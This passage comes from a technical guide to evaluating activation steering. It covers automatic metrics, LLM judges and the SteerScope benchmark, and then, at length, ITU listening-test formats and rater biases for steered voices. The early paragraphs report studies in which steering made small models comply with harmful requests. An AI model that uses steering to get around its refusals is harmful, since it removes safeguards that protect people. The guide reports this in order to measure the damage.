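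Perplexity doesn't always track quality, though. A fresh metaphor raises it, while a phrase that repeats endlessly can lower it, because after a few rounds the next word is easy to guess. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotated the activations of small models step by step through a full circle, from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back. Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity rose well above normal over more than half of the circle, where its text was often incoherent. Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity stayed closer to normal even when the model answered English prompts with refusals in other languages. It fell below normal where the model complied with harmful requests, so a developer who watched only perplexity would have mistaken the loss of safety for an improvement.

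A language model can also grade the text directly. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate fluency as 0, 1 or 2. They told it to ignore relevance, completeness and coherence with the wider context. They used separate prompts to rate whether the text is on topic and whether it expresses the target concept, and both also exclude coherence. A fluent, on-topic reply that contradicts itself could therefore get full marks on all three. The model also receives at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, so its ratings can't reflect problems that appear later in an answer.

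The evidence that this judge matches people comes from AxBench, an earlier benchmark that used the same prompts. Five people each rated 30 steered texts. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.58 with the judge's. The judge therefore agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a modest standard. Averaging over more people cancels their individual quirks, but the judge's quirks remain in its scores however many texts it rates. Five people is also a small sample. The study by Diallo and colleagues had 190 readers, which allows a larger comparison with automatic scores.

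### SteerScope

The grades from GPT-4o-mini are part of SteerScope, the test suite that Yang and colleagues built to compare steering methods on equal terms. They tested 23 methods on two sizes of the language model Gemma-2. Nineteen of the methods edit activations, and the other four use prompts or further training. One of the 15 metrics measures the target effect, or how clearly the text expresses a given concept. Eleven measure side effects on areas such as fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

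To compare methods, the researchers rescaled each of the eleven side-effect measures to its possible range and averaged them. Every activation method that had a stronger target effect than prompting also caused more side effects. The all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range.

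Weighting every measure equally is debatable, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them on both models. When the random weights favoured only a few measures, the share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find an activation method that beats prompting.

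The average also gives little weight to fluency, though a reader would notice its loss first. If steering reduced fluency from 2 to 0 and changed nothing else, the composite would rise by only 1/11, or 0.09. Pure gibberish would raise the composite more, because it would also fail the metrics that score written answers, such as relevance and mathematics. But five of the eleven metrics come from multiple-choice tests, which the researchers scored from the probabilities of the candidate answers, so the model didn't have to write anything.

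The measured damage also depends on the prompts. On the smaller model, an ordinary difference-of-means vector added the concept about equally well in English and in four other languages, with gains of 0.31 in both cases, but fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the others.

### Damage that people miss

Some damage needs an automatic test because raters cannot perceive it. If a station announcement says "platform nine" instead of "platform five", a listener without the script will hear a natural sentence, but the word error rate will count the mistake.

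Automatic scores can also catch lost knowledge that readers miss. Suppose steering lowers a chatbot's accuracy on factual questions from 70% to 65%. Someone who reads 20 answers will see one extra error on average, and will notice it only if they know the right answer. A benchmark with thousands of questions measures the loss easily. Its result still needs checking, because a lower score doesn't always mean that the model has lost knowledge. Vu and Nguyen found that one steered model often solved school math problems correctly but wrote the answer in the wrong format, which the strict scoring rule counted as a failure.

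Changes in what a model refuses, or in whom it agrees with, are also hard to see in single replies. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three language models to answer harmful requests, to invent fewer facts or to show less bias, then measured other behaviours on 17 datasets. The largest unintended changes were in social behaviour, such as flattering the user, and in moral and political judgements. Performance on reasoning questions barely changed. Steering against invented facts moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. In one set-up it also made Llama-3.1-8B answer more harmful requests. A person rating ordinary replies for clarity would have no reason to suspect any of these changes. They would not see the model's replies to harmful requests, for example, so they couldn't notice that it refuses them less often.

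### Screening first, then listening

Suppose a developer has 40 combinations of layer and strength to compare. With 50 clips for each and ten ratings per clip, a full listening test would need 20,000 ratings. The developer can first use automatic scores to remove the settings that garble words, change the speaker or fail to produce the emotion. If four settings remain, the listening test needs 2,000 ratings, plus 500 for the unsteered baseline.

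Developers should use automatic scores only to reject settings that fail a fixed limit, not to pick the best one, because the setting with the highest predicted naturalness out of 40 is likely to be one that the predictor overrates. They also shouldn't use a predictor to reject kinds of speech it is known to misjudge, such as whispering. For those targets, they can screen on word errors alone or first compare the scores with a small set of human ratings. Including one or two rejected settings in the listening test is an easy way to check whether the screen rejected good voices.

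People then judge whether the few remaining versions sound natural or read well, and whether the target effect is noticeable. For a chatbot, these versions also go through the knowledge and refusal benchmarks, and a version that readers like can still fail them.

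## Choosing a test format

Once automatic scores have narrowed the candidates to a few steered versions of a voice, listeners have to judge them, and the test format determines what their answers can show. Most of the standard formats come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that publishes them as numbered recommendations. ITU designed them for telephone lines, broadcasts and codecs. A steered voice has no original recording, which causes problems in nearly every format. In the examples below, a developer has steered a voice to sound sad, and the voice reads "The shop closes at nine on Sundays."

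### Telling clips apart

In an ABX test, the listener can play three clips. A is the unsteered reading, B is the steered one, and X is a copy of either A or B, picked at random. The listener says which one X matches. Each answer is right or wrong rather than a rating on a scale, and someone who hears no difference will be right about half the time. If listeners do clearly better than that over many trials, they can tell the clips apart.

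Listeners who match X correctly in an ABX test may be relying on the target effect alone. If the steering works, the steered clip B sounds sad and the unsteered clip A doesn't, so listeners can match X by its sadness even when B has no flaw. Listeners could also tell apart two unsteered readings with different random seeds, because a single pause in a different place is enough. Testers can solve the seed problem by playing several clips from each setting and making X a new clip from one of the settings, but listeners can still match X by its sadness.

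ABX is more useful when listeners can't tell steered clips from unsteered ones. If the test had enough trials to reveal a difference, this result means that steering did no audible damage to those sentences. It also means that steering had no audible target effect on them, which is sometimes what the developer wants. For example, a vector might be meant to make condolences sound sadder without changing how opening hours sound, and ABX can check the opening hours.

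### Comparing two clips

In a paired preference test, the listener hears two versions in random order and picks the better one. The test measures how often each version wins, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. A version with a faint click that everyone notices can lose as often as one with a badly slurred sentence. If steering makes a voice sad, listeners who are asked which voice they prefer may choose the unsteered one because they would rather not listen to a sad person. Asking "Which voice sounds more like a real person speaking?" reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

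Comparison category rating also measures the size of the difference between two clips. The format is defined in P.800, ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), which is still the current edition. The listener hears two clips with the same words and rates the second against the first, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Half the listeners hear the steered clip first, so the tester reverses the sign of their ratings before averaging. If one listener gives the steered clip −2 and another, who heard it first, gives the unsteered clip +1, the second rating becomes −1 and the average, called the comparison MOS, is −1.5. Unlike a scale that measures only damage, this one can also record an improvement, and steering sometimes raised naturalness in the listening test by Wang and colleagues.

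People judge some kinds of damage to speech differently when they can also hear a clean copy. Naderi, Möller and Cutler (2021), in *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, had online raters compare degraded telephone speech with clean originals, then compared the results with laboratory ratings of the same clips heard alone. The two rankings of 48 kinds of degradation mostly agreed. But speech that had lost 20% of its data packets ranked last when people heard it alone and 22nd when they could also hear the clean copy. Naderi and colleagues suspect that the gaps bothered listeners less because they had learned the words from the clean copy. Changes in tone colour ranked worse when listeners had the clean copy. Speech passed through a narrow filter fell from 25th place to 37th, probably because listeners could hear how the voice should have sounded.

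A paired test of a steered voice may underestimate how garbled the words are and overestimate the change in timbre, some of which may be intended. Testers who use pairs should check intelligibility separately, with sentences the listener hasn't already heard. Paired ratings also take about twice as long as single ones, because the listener has to hear two clips for each rating.

Playback controls can affect listeners' ratings. In the first version of the online test, listeners could play the two clips in any order, and some rated the wrong one. The second version played the clips in sequence, with one second of silence between them, and the question referred to "the second clip".

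### Rating one clip at a time

The most common format is absolute category rating, also from P.800. The listener hears one clip, typically four to eight seconds long, and rates its quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average over listeners is the MOS. The format measures how good a voice sounds to someone who has nothing to compare it with, which is how most users will hear it.

That also limits what it can detect. If steering has turned the speaker into a different person, each clip may still sound natural, and raters won't mark it down. Small losses are also hard to detect, and Naderi and colleagues describe the paired formats as better suited to subtle differences. If asked only about "quality", some raters may mark a sad voice down for being dull. Scores also depend on the other clips in the session, a bias that the next section explains. A MOS of 3.9 in one study can't be compared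 with 4.1 in another, so unsteered clips have to be in the same session as the steered ones.

The current standard for online panels is P.808, ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021). It covers single-clip, degradation and comparison ratings, along with speech in noise. Moving online need not reduce accuracy much. For 48 kinds of telephone speech, single-clip scores from an online panel correlated at 0.98 with the laboratory's. However, each score averaged roughly 200 ratings, and the set ranged from good speech to very bad, so distinguishing two slightly different steering strengths would be harder.

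### Rating damage against a reference

P.800 also includes degradation category rating. The listener hears a clip identified as the reference, then rates a second clip from 5 (degradation is inaudible) to 1 (degradation is very annoying). This works well for a codec. But if the reference is an unsteered reading and the second clip is steered to sound sad, the listener has to decide whether sadness is a degradation and how annoying it is. Some will ignore it and others will subtract a point or two. Listeners also can't use the scale to say that a steered clip sounds better than the reference. The method makes sense only if both clips are about equally sad.

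BS.1116, ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), is for faults that only a trained ear can catch. The listener has three clips. A is the known reference, while B and C are a hidden copy of it and the processed version, in random order. The listener grades B and C against A on a scale from 5.0 (imperceptible) to 1.0 (very annoying). The hidden copy should get 5.0, so the grades also show whether the listener can hear the fault at all.

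The ITU's instructions tell listeners to treat any difference from the reference as an impairment. If an actor recorded the same sentence neutrally and sadly, the sad recording would count as impaired when compared against the neutral one. The clips also have to be closely aligned, because memory for fine detail in sound is short and listeners switch between clips in the middle of a phrase. Sad speech that is slower than the neutral clip falls out of alignment within a few words.

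BS.1116 could still be useful in the narrow case where a developer steers only the acoustic decoder. If the steered and unsteered clips share the same speech tokens and starting noise, they may have nearly the same timing. Trained listeners could then find the lowest steering strength at which the edit becomes audible, whether as emotion or as damage. ITU cautions that results from such experts aren't primarily meant to apply to the general public.

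### MUSHRA

MUSHRA is the format for faults that are easy to hear. ITU published the current edition of the standard, BS.1534-3, in 2015 under the title *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems*. On each trial, the listener sees a labelled reference and a row of sliders, one for each unlabelled clip. These clips are the outputs of the systems under test, a hidden copy of the reference and at least two anchors. Each slider runs from 0 to 100, with five equal bands from "bad" to "excellent". The listener can switch freely among the clips. There should be no more than 12 clips, each about ten seconds long.

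For a steering study, a trial might contain three steering strengths, a prompted version, two anchors and the hidden reference, for a total of seven sliders. According to the ITU, people usually start with a rough estimate, then sort the clips, then settle on grades. Direct comparison makes the format sensitive, because two versions may seem equally far from the reference on separate trials even though one is plainly better when they are heard side by side.

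Listeners usually rate "basic audio quality", which the ITU defines as covering any and all differences from the reference. If the reference is the unsteered reading, scores will probably fall across strengths 1, 2 and 3 simply because the readings sound sadder, and the chart would look the same as one showing growing damage.

MUSHRA also suits only a limited range of quality, ideally one where scores fall between 20 and 80. ITU warns that the results may be invalid if most scores are above 80. If every steered voice scores 90 in a pilot, that is a reason to switch to comparison ratings. ITU also complains that people often use the name for tests without a reference or anchors. A study that leaves these out should say so and call its test "MUSHRA-style".

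### Separate scales for separate faults

Noise suppression is perhaps the closest thing to steering in telephone engineering. Its target effect is less background noise, and its typical collateral damage is a distorted voice. A single rating can't separate the two, because under heavy suppression the quieter background may raise the rating as much as the distorted voice lowers it. In P.835, listeners therefore rate the speech signal, the background noise and the overall quality separately. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing*, adapted the format for online panels and published software for it.

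For the sad voice, a sadness scale could replace the noise scale. Listeners would rate how sad the speaker sounds, how natural the speech is, and how good the clip is overall. Researchers could then easily tell a steering strength that raises sadness from 2 to 4 and leaves naturalness at 4.2 from one that raises sadness just as much but cuts naturalness to 3.

ITU's P.804, *Subjective diagnostic test method for conversational speech quality analysis* (2017), divides faults more finely. It covers telephone conversations and has scales for seven kinds of degradation, four of which concern listening: noisiness, discontinuity (gaps and breaks), coloration (an altered tone) and unsuitable loudness. ITU's P.806 (2014), written for speech samples, has six degradation scales. Both standards are for untrained listeners, so a developer can ask about particular faults without recruiting experts.

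Noise, gaps, unclear tone and unsuitable volume are faults of telephone lines. A steered voice can have none of them and still stress every word in the wrong place. Better scales for steering would cover how much effort it takes to understand the words, whether the rhythm fits the sentence, how hoarse the voice is, and whether it sounds like the same person as in a short sample of the original voice.

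Each scale needs its own set of ratings, so four scales would turn the 2,500 ratings in the earlier screening example into 10,000. Asking all the questions about a clip at once saves playing time, but the ITU advises against it in MUSHRA because several questions can overburden or confuse the listener. The tester can instead replay the clip for each question or give each question to a different group of listeners.

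### When there is no correct version

Choosing a reference takes care even when a correct version exists. In *ODAQ-Collection*, Wu, Torcoli and colleagues (2026) used a modified codec to damage the stereo image of recordings by controlled amounts. The codec might have changed the sound slightly on its own, so they used its output without the deliberate damage as the reference, rather than the original recording. This was meant to ensure that any lost points came from the deliberate damage alone.

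By the same logic, the reference for a steered voice should be the unsteered voice, because it shares the underlying model's faults. But the unsteered voice lacks the intended emotion. A human recording can supply that emotion, but it won't have the model's faults. The ideal reference would be the model's own sad reading without any damage from steering, which is what the developer is trying to produce.

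*Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (Lerch, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reference matters less for speech than for music, because listeners have clear expectations of how speech should sound. In music, a harsh, distorted synthesizer may be a fault or what the composer wanted, so someone who steers a piece towards "aggressive" can't count every rough sound as damage.

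The easiest remedy is to ask about one attribute at a time, without mentioning the target effect. "How easy was it to understand every word?" is safer than "How good was this clip?" If the question has to mention the emotion, it can take it for granted, as in "How natural does this sound for a sad person?" But raters who know the voice should be sad may excuse a slurred word as part of the performance.

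*LiLAC* (Baker and Nistal, 2025) used a separate test for each question. The system isn't activation steering, but the same two questions apply, since it adds a small network to a music generator to make it follow given chords. In one MUSHRA-style test, 14 people rated audio quality. In another, 11 people rated how well the music fitted the chords.

| Version | Audio quality | Fit with the chords |
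|---|---|---|
| Real recording | 61.5 | 82.3 |
| Three controlled generators | 56.4 to 60.6 | 65.9 to 68.6 |
| Low anchor | 26.4 | 12.5 |

The generated music sounded nearly as good as the recordings but seemed to fit the chords less well, a difference that a single overall rating would have hidden. The quality test didn't include the same generator without the added control, so it can't show whether the control reduced quality. With margins of error of four to five points, it could also have missed a modest loss.

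Even when a test names the attribute to rate, raters still decide what counts as a fault. Naderi and colleagues repeated a comparison test from the early 1990s with the original recordings, and their results had a correlation of only 0.17 with the old laboratory results. The original listeners had barely penalised background noise, even though they could compare each noisy clip with a clean one. They may have expected a telephone call to be noisy, or they may not have heard the noise because they were listening with one ear in a loud test room. Three new online runs agreed closely with each other, so the format itself was repeatable. The instructions for a steering test should therefore state what the voice is for.

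Another approach is to compare clips that have the same target effect. The developer finds the steering strength at which the steered voice sounds as sad as a prompted one, as described earlier, then runs a comparison test between the two. Listeners can no longer tell the clips apart by how sad they sound, so a difference in naturalness is more likely to be damage. This approach requires a pilot study, and it only measures damage relative to prompting. If both methods make the voice hoarse, listeners will rate the clips "about the same".

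Matching the average sadness of two settings and keeping all their clips is safer than matching individual clips. If the steered voice usually sounds sadder than the prompted one, and the tester keeps only the pairs that sound equally sad, the remaining steered clips will tend to be ones in which steering had an unusually weak effect. Those clips may also have less damage than usual. Clips with equal ratings can also express different kinds of sadness, such as quiet resignation and open weeping, which may not sound equally natural.

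A human recording of the target style comes closest to a real reference. Many speech models can copy a voice from a short sample, so an actor can record a neutral sample for the model to copy, plus the test sentences in both a neutral and a sad tone. The synthetic voice then imitates the same person who recorded the reference. In MUSHRA, listeners would grade the unsteered voice against the neutral recordings and the steered voice against the sad ones. If the unsteered voice scores 80 out of 100 and the steered voice 65, the model's own faults account for about 20 of the lost points and steering for about 15. This split is only approximate, since a one-point loss may not mean the same thing for neutral and sad sentences.

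Recording an actor requires paid studio time, and the result is only one of many good ways to read a sentence sadly. If the actor's voice breaks and the steered voice is only subdued, a listener who grades the steered voice by its similarity to the recording will mark it down even without finding a fault in it. Recording two or three different readings by the same actor would help, because listeners could then grade one good reading against another. If that reading scores 75, then 75 is about the highest score to expect for a steered voice.

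The last option is to do without a reference. The ITU standard for this is BS.2132, *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019). Listeners still hear several versions side by side, but none is labelled as the reference. A post in *MUSHRA test with open reference; and then without open reference*, a discussion on a mailing list for hearing researchers, describes the method as a set of MUSHRA-like pages, each for one perceptual attribute. This suits a comparison of several steering strengths because it doesn't require treating the neutral reading as correct.

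Without a reference, however, listeners don't know what a score of 100 sounds like. In the test by Baker and Nistal, all the clips were unlabelled, and even the real recordings averaged only 61.5 for quality. Differences between versions can still be meaningful, but absolute scores aren't. A voice that scores 60 in such a test may be poor or as good as a recording, and the only way to tell is to compare its score with those of hidden unsteered clips and hidden anchors rated in the same session.

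### Building anchors for steering

ITU's standard MUSHRA anchors are copies of the reference with frequencies above 3.5 kHz (low anchor) or 7 kHz (middle anchor) removed, which makes them sound muffled. Steering is more likely to garble words or distort the rhythm, and a listener can't easily say whether a muffled voice is better or worse than a slurred one. ITU says that anchors should resemble the faults under test.

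The natural low anchor is output steered with the same vector at a strength known to break it. With the system built by Xie and colleagues, a tester might use a strength of 3 for the low anchor and try 2.5 for the middle one. Wu and colleagues did something similar with stereo sound. They produced their worst quality level by setting the parameter that controls the distortion outside its valid range, which made the stereo image unstable. Expert listeners typically rated this worse than an image that was merely too narrow.

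ITU has rules for new anchors that also work as a checklist for a pilot:

- The low and middle anchors should score about 20 to 30 points apart.
- They should damage all test material to a similar degree.
- Listeners should find them more like the systems under test than the standard anchors are.
- The systems under test should keep roughly the same ranking as with the standard anchors.

Equal damage is the hardest of these to achieve. At a steering strength high enough to break the speech, one sentence may come out almost clean and another as silence. The tester can generate many clips at that strength and keep those with, say, 30% to 50% of the words wrong. Picking clips this way would be cheating for a system under test, but it is acceptable for an anchor because an anchor only has to be reliably bad.

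An anchor made by over-steering will often be the saddest clip on the page as well as the worst, so listeners may learn to treat sadness as a sign of low quality. To avoid this, the tester can make an anchor without the emotion by steering the voice with a random vector until its words break up. This may take a much greater strength, since random vectors did little harm at normal strength in Kuli's experiment. If the study compares two steering methods, an anchor made with only one of them may also draw attention to that method's typical faults, so it is fairer to include one from each.

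A sample with only one kind of fault may not be rated at the bottom of the scale. When Wu and colleagues removed the stereo effect entirely, listeners still rated the result "fair" because the sound was otherwise good. Likewise, a completely monotonous but clear voice might be a good middle anchor but a poor low one.

The right anchor depends on the attribute. Baker and Nistal used a heavily compressed copy of the real recording as the low anchor for audio quality, and music generated without any chord control for fit with the chords. In a steering test, the low anchor for naturalness could be the over-steered voice, while the low anchor for sadness would be the unsteered voice.

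Anchors can't make separate studies comparable. ITU says that testers should not use them to rescale the results of one test to match another.

### Letting raters describe what is wrong

All of these formats measure only the damage that somebody thought of. If nobody expected steering to make the speaker sound out of breath, no scale will cover it, and the fault will appear only as a vague loss of naturalness. Similarly, when Diallo and colleagues steered a story about a 1980s family towards anger, the family became poor, and a clarity scale would have missed the change.

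The simplest way to find such faults is to play clips to a small group and ask, before they see any scale, "Did anything about this voice strike you as odd? Describe it in your own words." Some of the clips should be unsteered, without being labelled as such, because people who are asked for faults usually find some. If, for example, "breathless", "gasping" or "as if she had been running" appears in 12 of 40 comments on steered clips and 3 of 40 on unsteered ones, the developer can add a breathlessness scale to the main test. That test needs new clips and new raters, because comments used to choose the scale can't also confirm that steering makes the voice sound breathless.

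Brewers have a way to combine description with a test of whether people noticed a difference. In *What's the Difference?*, a workshop exercise from the American Society of Brewing Chemists, seven tasters compared chocolate stouts made with malt from two suppliers. They tasted a labelled reference and then two coded samples, one of which was identical to it. They had to pick the different one and comment. A comment from someone who picked wrongly probably describes an imagined difference, so the experimenter can give it less weight.

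In a steering study, the different sample could be the steered voice, and the reference could be a prompted voice that sounds about as sad. If the two weren't matched for sadness, most of the comments would just be "sadder".

Free comments take time to read and sort, and people may use different words for the same thing, such as "robotic" and "flat". Testers therefore have to group the comments and agree on a short definition and an example clip for each attribute. The ITU's *Methods for selecting and describing attributes and terms* (2017) covers this preparatory work. Comments are also a poor guide to the size of a fault, since people mention what is easy to put into words. They are most useful in the pilot, but one optional comment box at the end of the main test is an easy way to catch what the pilot missed.

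### From question to format

| Question | Format | Compare the steered voice with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does steering leave these sentences audibly unchanged? | ABX | Unsteered clips, several per setting | Listeners respond to the target effect |
| At what strength does a decoder edit first become audible? | BS.1116 | The unsteered clip with identical timing | Any change counts as damage |
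| Does the voice sound natural on its own? | Single-clip rating (P.800; P.808 online) | Hidden unsteered clips in the same session | Misses small losses and a changed speaker |
| Which of two methods does less damage, and by how much? | Comparison rating (P.800) | A voice with the same average sadness | Misses faults that both methods share |
| How annoying is the damage? | Degradation rating (P.800) | A clean reading with the same emotion | Can't record an improvement |
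| How far do several versions fall short of good acted speech? | MUSHRA (BS.1534) | Acted recordings in the same voice, plus anchors | Penalises a different but equally good reading |
| How do several strengths compare when there is no correct version? | Side-by-side rating without a reference (BS.2132) | Each other, hidden unsteered clips and anchors | The overall level means little |
| Which faults does steering cause? | Separate scales, modelled on P.835 and P.804 | Unsteered clips rated on the same scales | Finds only the faults on the list |
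| Has steering spoiled something nobody listed? | Free description | Unlabelled clips with a similar emotion | Doesn't measure the size of the fault |

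## Biases that distort ratings of steered output

Listeners' ratings can still be systematically wrong when a blind test hides which clips come from the steered model. Zielinski, Rumsey and Bech (2008), in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests*, traced such errors to personal taste, mood, expectations, the look of the equipment and how people turn what they hear into a number. The errors can reach 40% of the scale, which is 40 points in a MUSHRA test or 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5, nearly as much as the worst loss of naturalness in the test by Wang and colleagues.

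Biases are harmful when they stretch or shrink the difference in scores between steered and unsteered clips, or when they affect only the steered clips. An error that lowers every score in a session equally does not change that difference.

### Imagined differences, order, loudness and expectation

People often report a difference between two identical clips. *Can You Trust Your Ears?*, a paper in the Audio Engineering Society's library, re-examines published blind tests and reports a strong tendency to do this in every test that allowed the analysis. A question such as "Which sounds better?" implies that one clip does, and a listener may notice a breath the second time that they missed the first time. In a steering test, some "slightly worse" votes will therefore not reflect any difference in the sound.

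Testers can measure this tendency by including pairs in which both clips are the same file. If listeners report a difference in 40% of those pairs and in 45% of the steered pairs, they hear little of what the steering changed. The pairs with two random seeds described earlier can't replace identical pairs, because they contain real differences in pauses and melody. Identical pairs take up listening time, though, and people who recognise a repeated clip may start answering "no difference" whenever they are unsure.

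Listeners can also favour a clip because of its position. They may remember the second clip better, or follow it more easily because they already know the words. Suppose 60% of listeners would pick the second of two equally good clips. If the steered clip always plays second, it will win 60% of the votes. Playing each pair in both orders brings its share to 50%. AI judges can have a much stronger preference than this. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, had speech-judging models compare concise and wordier versions of the same sentence. One model chose the second clip in 91.6% of the comparisons where it named a winner. The paper gives no comparable figure for people.

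Each trial influences how listeners rate the next one, and reversing the order doesn't remove this effect. A slightly hoarse clip may sound fine after a garbled one and poor after a clean one. Using a random order for each listener spreads the effect over all the settings, but it still adds noise to the ratings.

Raters also tend to favor louder clips. Huo and colleagues asked 15 people which of two clips had better overall naturalness and speech quality. In 12 of the pairs, the clips were the same recording at two volumes, 6 decibels apart. The louder copy got 61% of the votes, with ties counted as half. Since sad voices are usually quieter than neutral ones, a voice steered to sound sad starts at a disadvantage. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* advises researchers to watch for volume differences between systems and points to a common program for levelling clips. Levelling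 an emotional voice removes part of the target effect and amplifies any hiss in the quiet clips. A tester can use levelled clips to measure naturalness and clips at their original volume to measure sadness.

Instructions can create expectations. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study with 42 listeners, one group learned about "anchors" during training. That group rated muffled clips substantially lower when the clips served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled clips. The paper attributes the drop to the training, but the neighbouring clips also differed and may explain part of it.

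Telling raters nothing about steering or anchors is an obvious precaution, but they can still hear the emotion. A listener who hears the same voice sound neutral in some clips and sad in others may guess that the sad clips were altered and start searching them for flaws. Adding sad clips made in another way, such as acted recordings or prompted speech, helps because raters can then no longer identify the steered clips by their sadness.

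### How neighbouring clips change a score

Raters tend to use the whole scale, however wide or narrow the range of quality they hear. This is called range-equalising bias, and some researchers compare it to measuring with a rubber ruler.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, built on an earlier test in which listeners rated speech from 187 sources, from old synthesisers to human recordings. They ran four new tests with 200 new listeners in total, each using only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 sources. In the original test, nobody gave any of the top 11 sources a rating of 1. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s, and the lowest-ranked of them scored 1.28 points lower than it had originally. Each source had more than 300 ratings in both tests, so chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

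The narrower test was also more sensitive. Among the top 11, it found statistically clear differences within 25 pairs, compared with only two in the original test. Listeners did not fully stretch their ratings to fill the scale. Most ratings were still high, so listeners kept some absolute sense of quality.

In a steering test, the same mild hoarseness can look serious or trivial depending on the other clips in the session. Suppose a session contains human recordings, the unsteered voice and a slightly hoarse steered voice. The hoarse voice is the worst in the session and might score 3.2. If the tester adds clips with half their words garbled, the hoarse voice might score 4.1, close to the unsteered voice. A developer could therefore make the damage look negligible by including a much worse system in the test.

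This is a drawback of the over-steered anchors recommended earlier. They fix the bottom of the scale but leave less of it for rating small losses. Cooper and Yamagishi advise keeping the range of quality fairly small when the goal is to distinguish similar systems. A steering study could use one session with broken clips to find where speech collapses, and another without them to compare usable steering strengths.

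*MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) proposes keeping the context constant by having each listener rate one system at a time, always beside the same reference and anchor, so competing systems can't affect the score. In a test of four speech codecs, the rescaled scores came within 0.53 points of those from a full MUSHRA test. The choice of anchor can still change the ranking. Stablecodec scored below ESC with a poor anchor, a result confirmed in a repeat test, but above ESC with a better one.

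Stimulus-spacing bias occurs because raters tend to space their scores evenly, so the score of a mid-quality clip depends on the other clips in the set, even when the best and worst clips stay the same. Zielinski (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, made two sets of 11 clips by removing high frequencies from a jazz-rock recording. One set contained mostly good versions and the other mostly poor ones. The clip with everything above 7 kHz removed was ninth best in the good set and fourth best in the poor set. Its average score differed by 27.3 points between the groups who heard the two sets.

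If spacing bias had been complete, listeners would have spaced the clips evenly from 0 to 100, and ninth place would have scored 20 and fourth place 70. The observed difference was a little over half of that. All 120 listeners were new to such tests. Experienced listeners seem to do somewhat better, though not well. Two earlier studies of experienced listeners found spacing effects of 22% and 17% of the scale. One of them, *Potential Biases in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues, 2007), also found a range-equalising effect of up to 13%, so MUSHRA's reference and anchors don't prevent either bias.

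A newer experiment in *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (Balyka and Zielinski, 2025) supports the finding. More than 120 inexperienced listeners rated two sets of clips whose quality was very unevenly spaced. The uneven spacing distorted the scale more than the printed quality labels did.

Spacing bias can hide the point at which steering becomes unsafe. Suppose a voice stays almost perfect up to a strength of 4 and collapses at 5. A listener who rates strengths 1 to 5 side by side may spread out their scores for the four good versions, and the chart will then show a steady decline instead of a sudden drop. Testers can use a pilot to choose versions that are roughly evenly spaced in quality, but the same bias affects the pilot's scores. A more reliable check, which needs twice as many listeners, is to copy Zielinski's design and have two groups rate the same few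 clips, each mixed with a different set of other clips. If both groups give the shared clips similar scores, the bias is small.

When Zielinski replaced the row of sliders with a single slider for the selected clip, the bias didn't shrink. Having each person rate just one clip leaves no other clips to compare it with, but it takes a very large panel, detects small differences less well and may introduce contraction bias, the tendency of unsure raters to avoid the ends of the scale. Contraction makes good clips score too low and bad clips too high, so it understates damage. Practice clips that cover the full range of quality can make raters less hesitant, but raters then stretch that range over the scale.

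Listeners also tend to place ratings at the printed labels. The University of Surrey's *Reports on Progress* describes a test in which listeners could choose any point on a continuous scale but picked the labelled points most often. A listener who rates both the steered and the unsteered voice exactly "good" records no loss of quality, even if they heard one. Zielinski's 2016 sequel to the 2008 review, *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, also warns against translating scores back into labels. A steered voice that scores 65 in a MUSHRA test falls in the band marked "good", but it might have been rated "fair" if the test had included different samples.

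### Why scores from different papers do not compare

Zielinski's sequel concludes that methods of assessing audio quality are inherently relative. A score shows how a clip compares with the others in the same test, as judged by that test's listeners. Cooper and Yamagishi illustrate this with Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser that scored 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 paper and 3.01 in a 2022 paper. The listeners, sentences and versions of the system all differed, so the drop has no single cause, but better competitors may well have contributed.

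Ratings also depend on who is on the panel. In the data analysed in *MOS-Bias* (2026), men scored both male and female voices about 0.1 points higher than women did. This is harmless if the same people rate every version, but it could change which of two papers appears to have the better result if their scores are close and their panels differ.

Measuring each paper's loss relative to its own unsteered baseline removes differences in the overall level of the scores, but it doesn't correct for raters stretching their scores to fill the scale. A loss of 0.3 points in a session full of broken clips may be worse damage than a loss of 0.6 in a session of excellent ones. To find out which of two steering methods does less harm, researchers have to put clips from both into the same session. They need access to both models to do this, since the samples on a demonstration page may be hand-picked.

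### Matching the reference

Listeners who are given a labelled reference may rate how closely a sample resembles it rather than how good it sounds. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) calls this reference-matching bias. The researchers collected 246,000 ratings of Hindi and Tamil speech from 492 people, who compared three synthesisers with human recordings of the same sentences. In the standard MUSHRA test in Tamil, the best synthesiser scored 71.4 and the human voice 85.2. But when 15 listeners compared the two without knowing which was which, they slightly preferred the synthesiser, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to +3.

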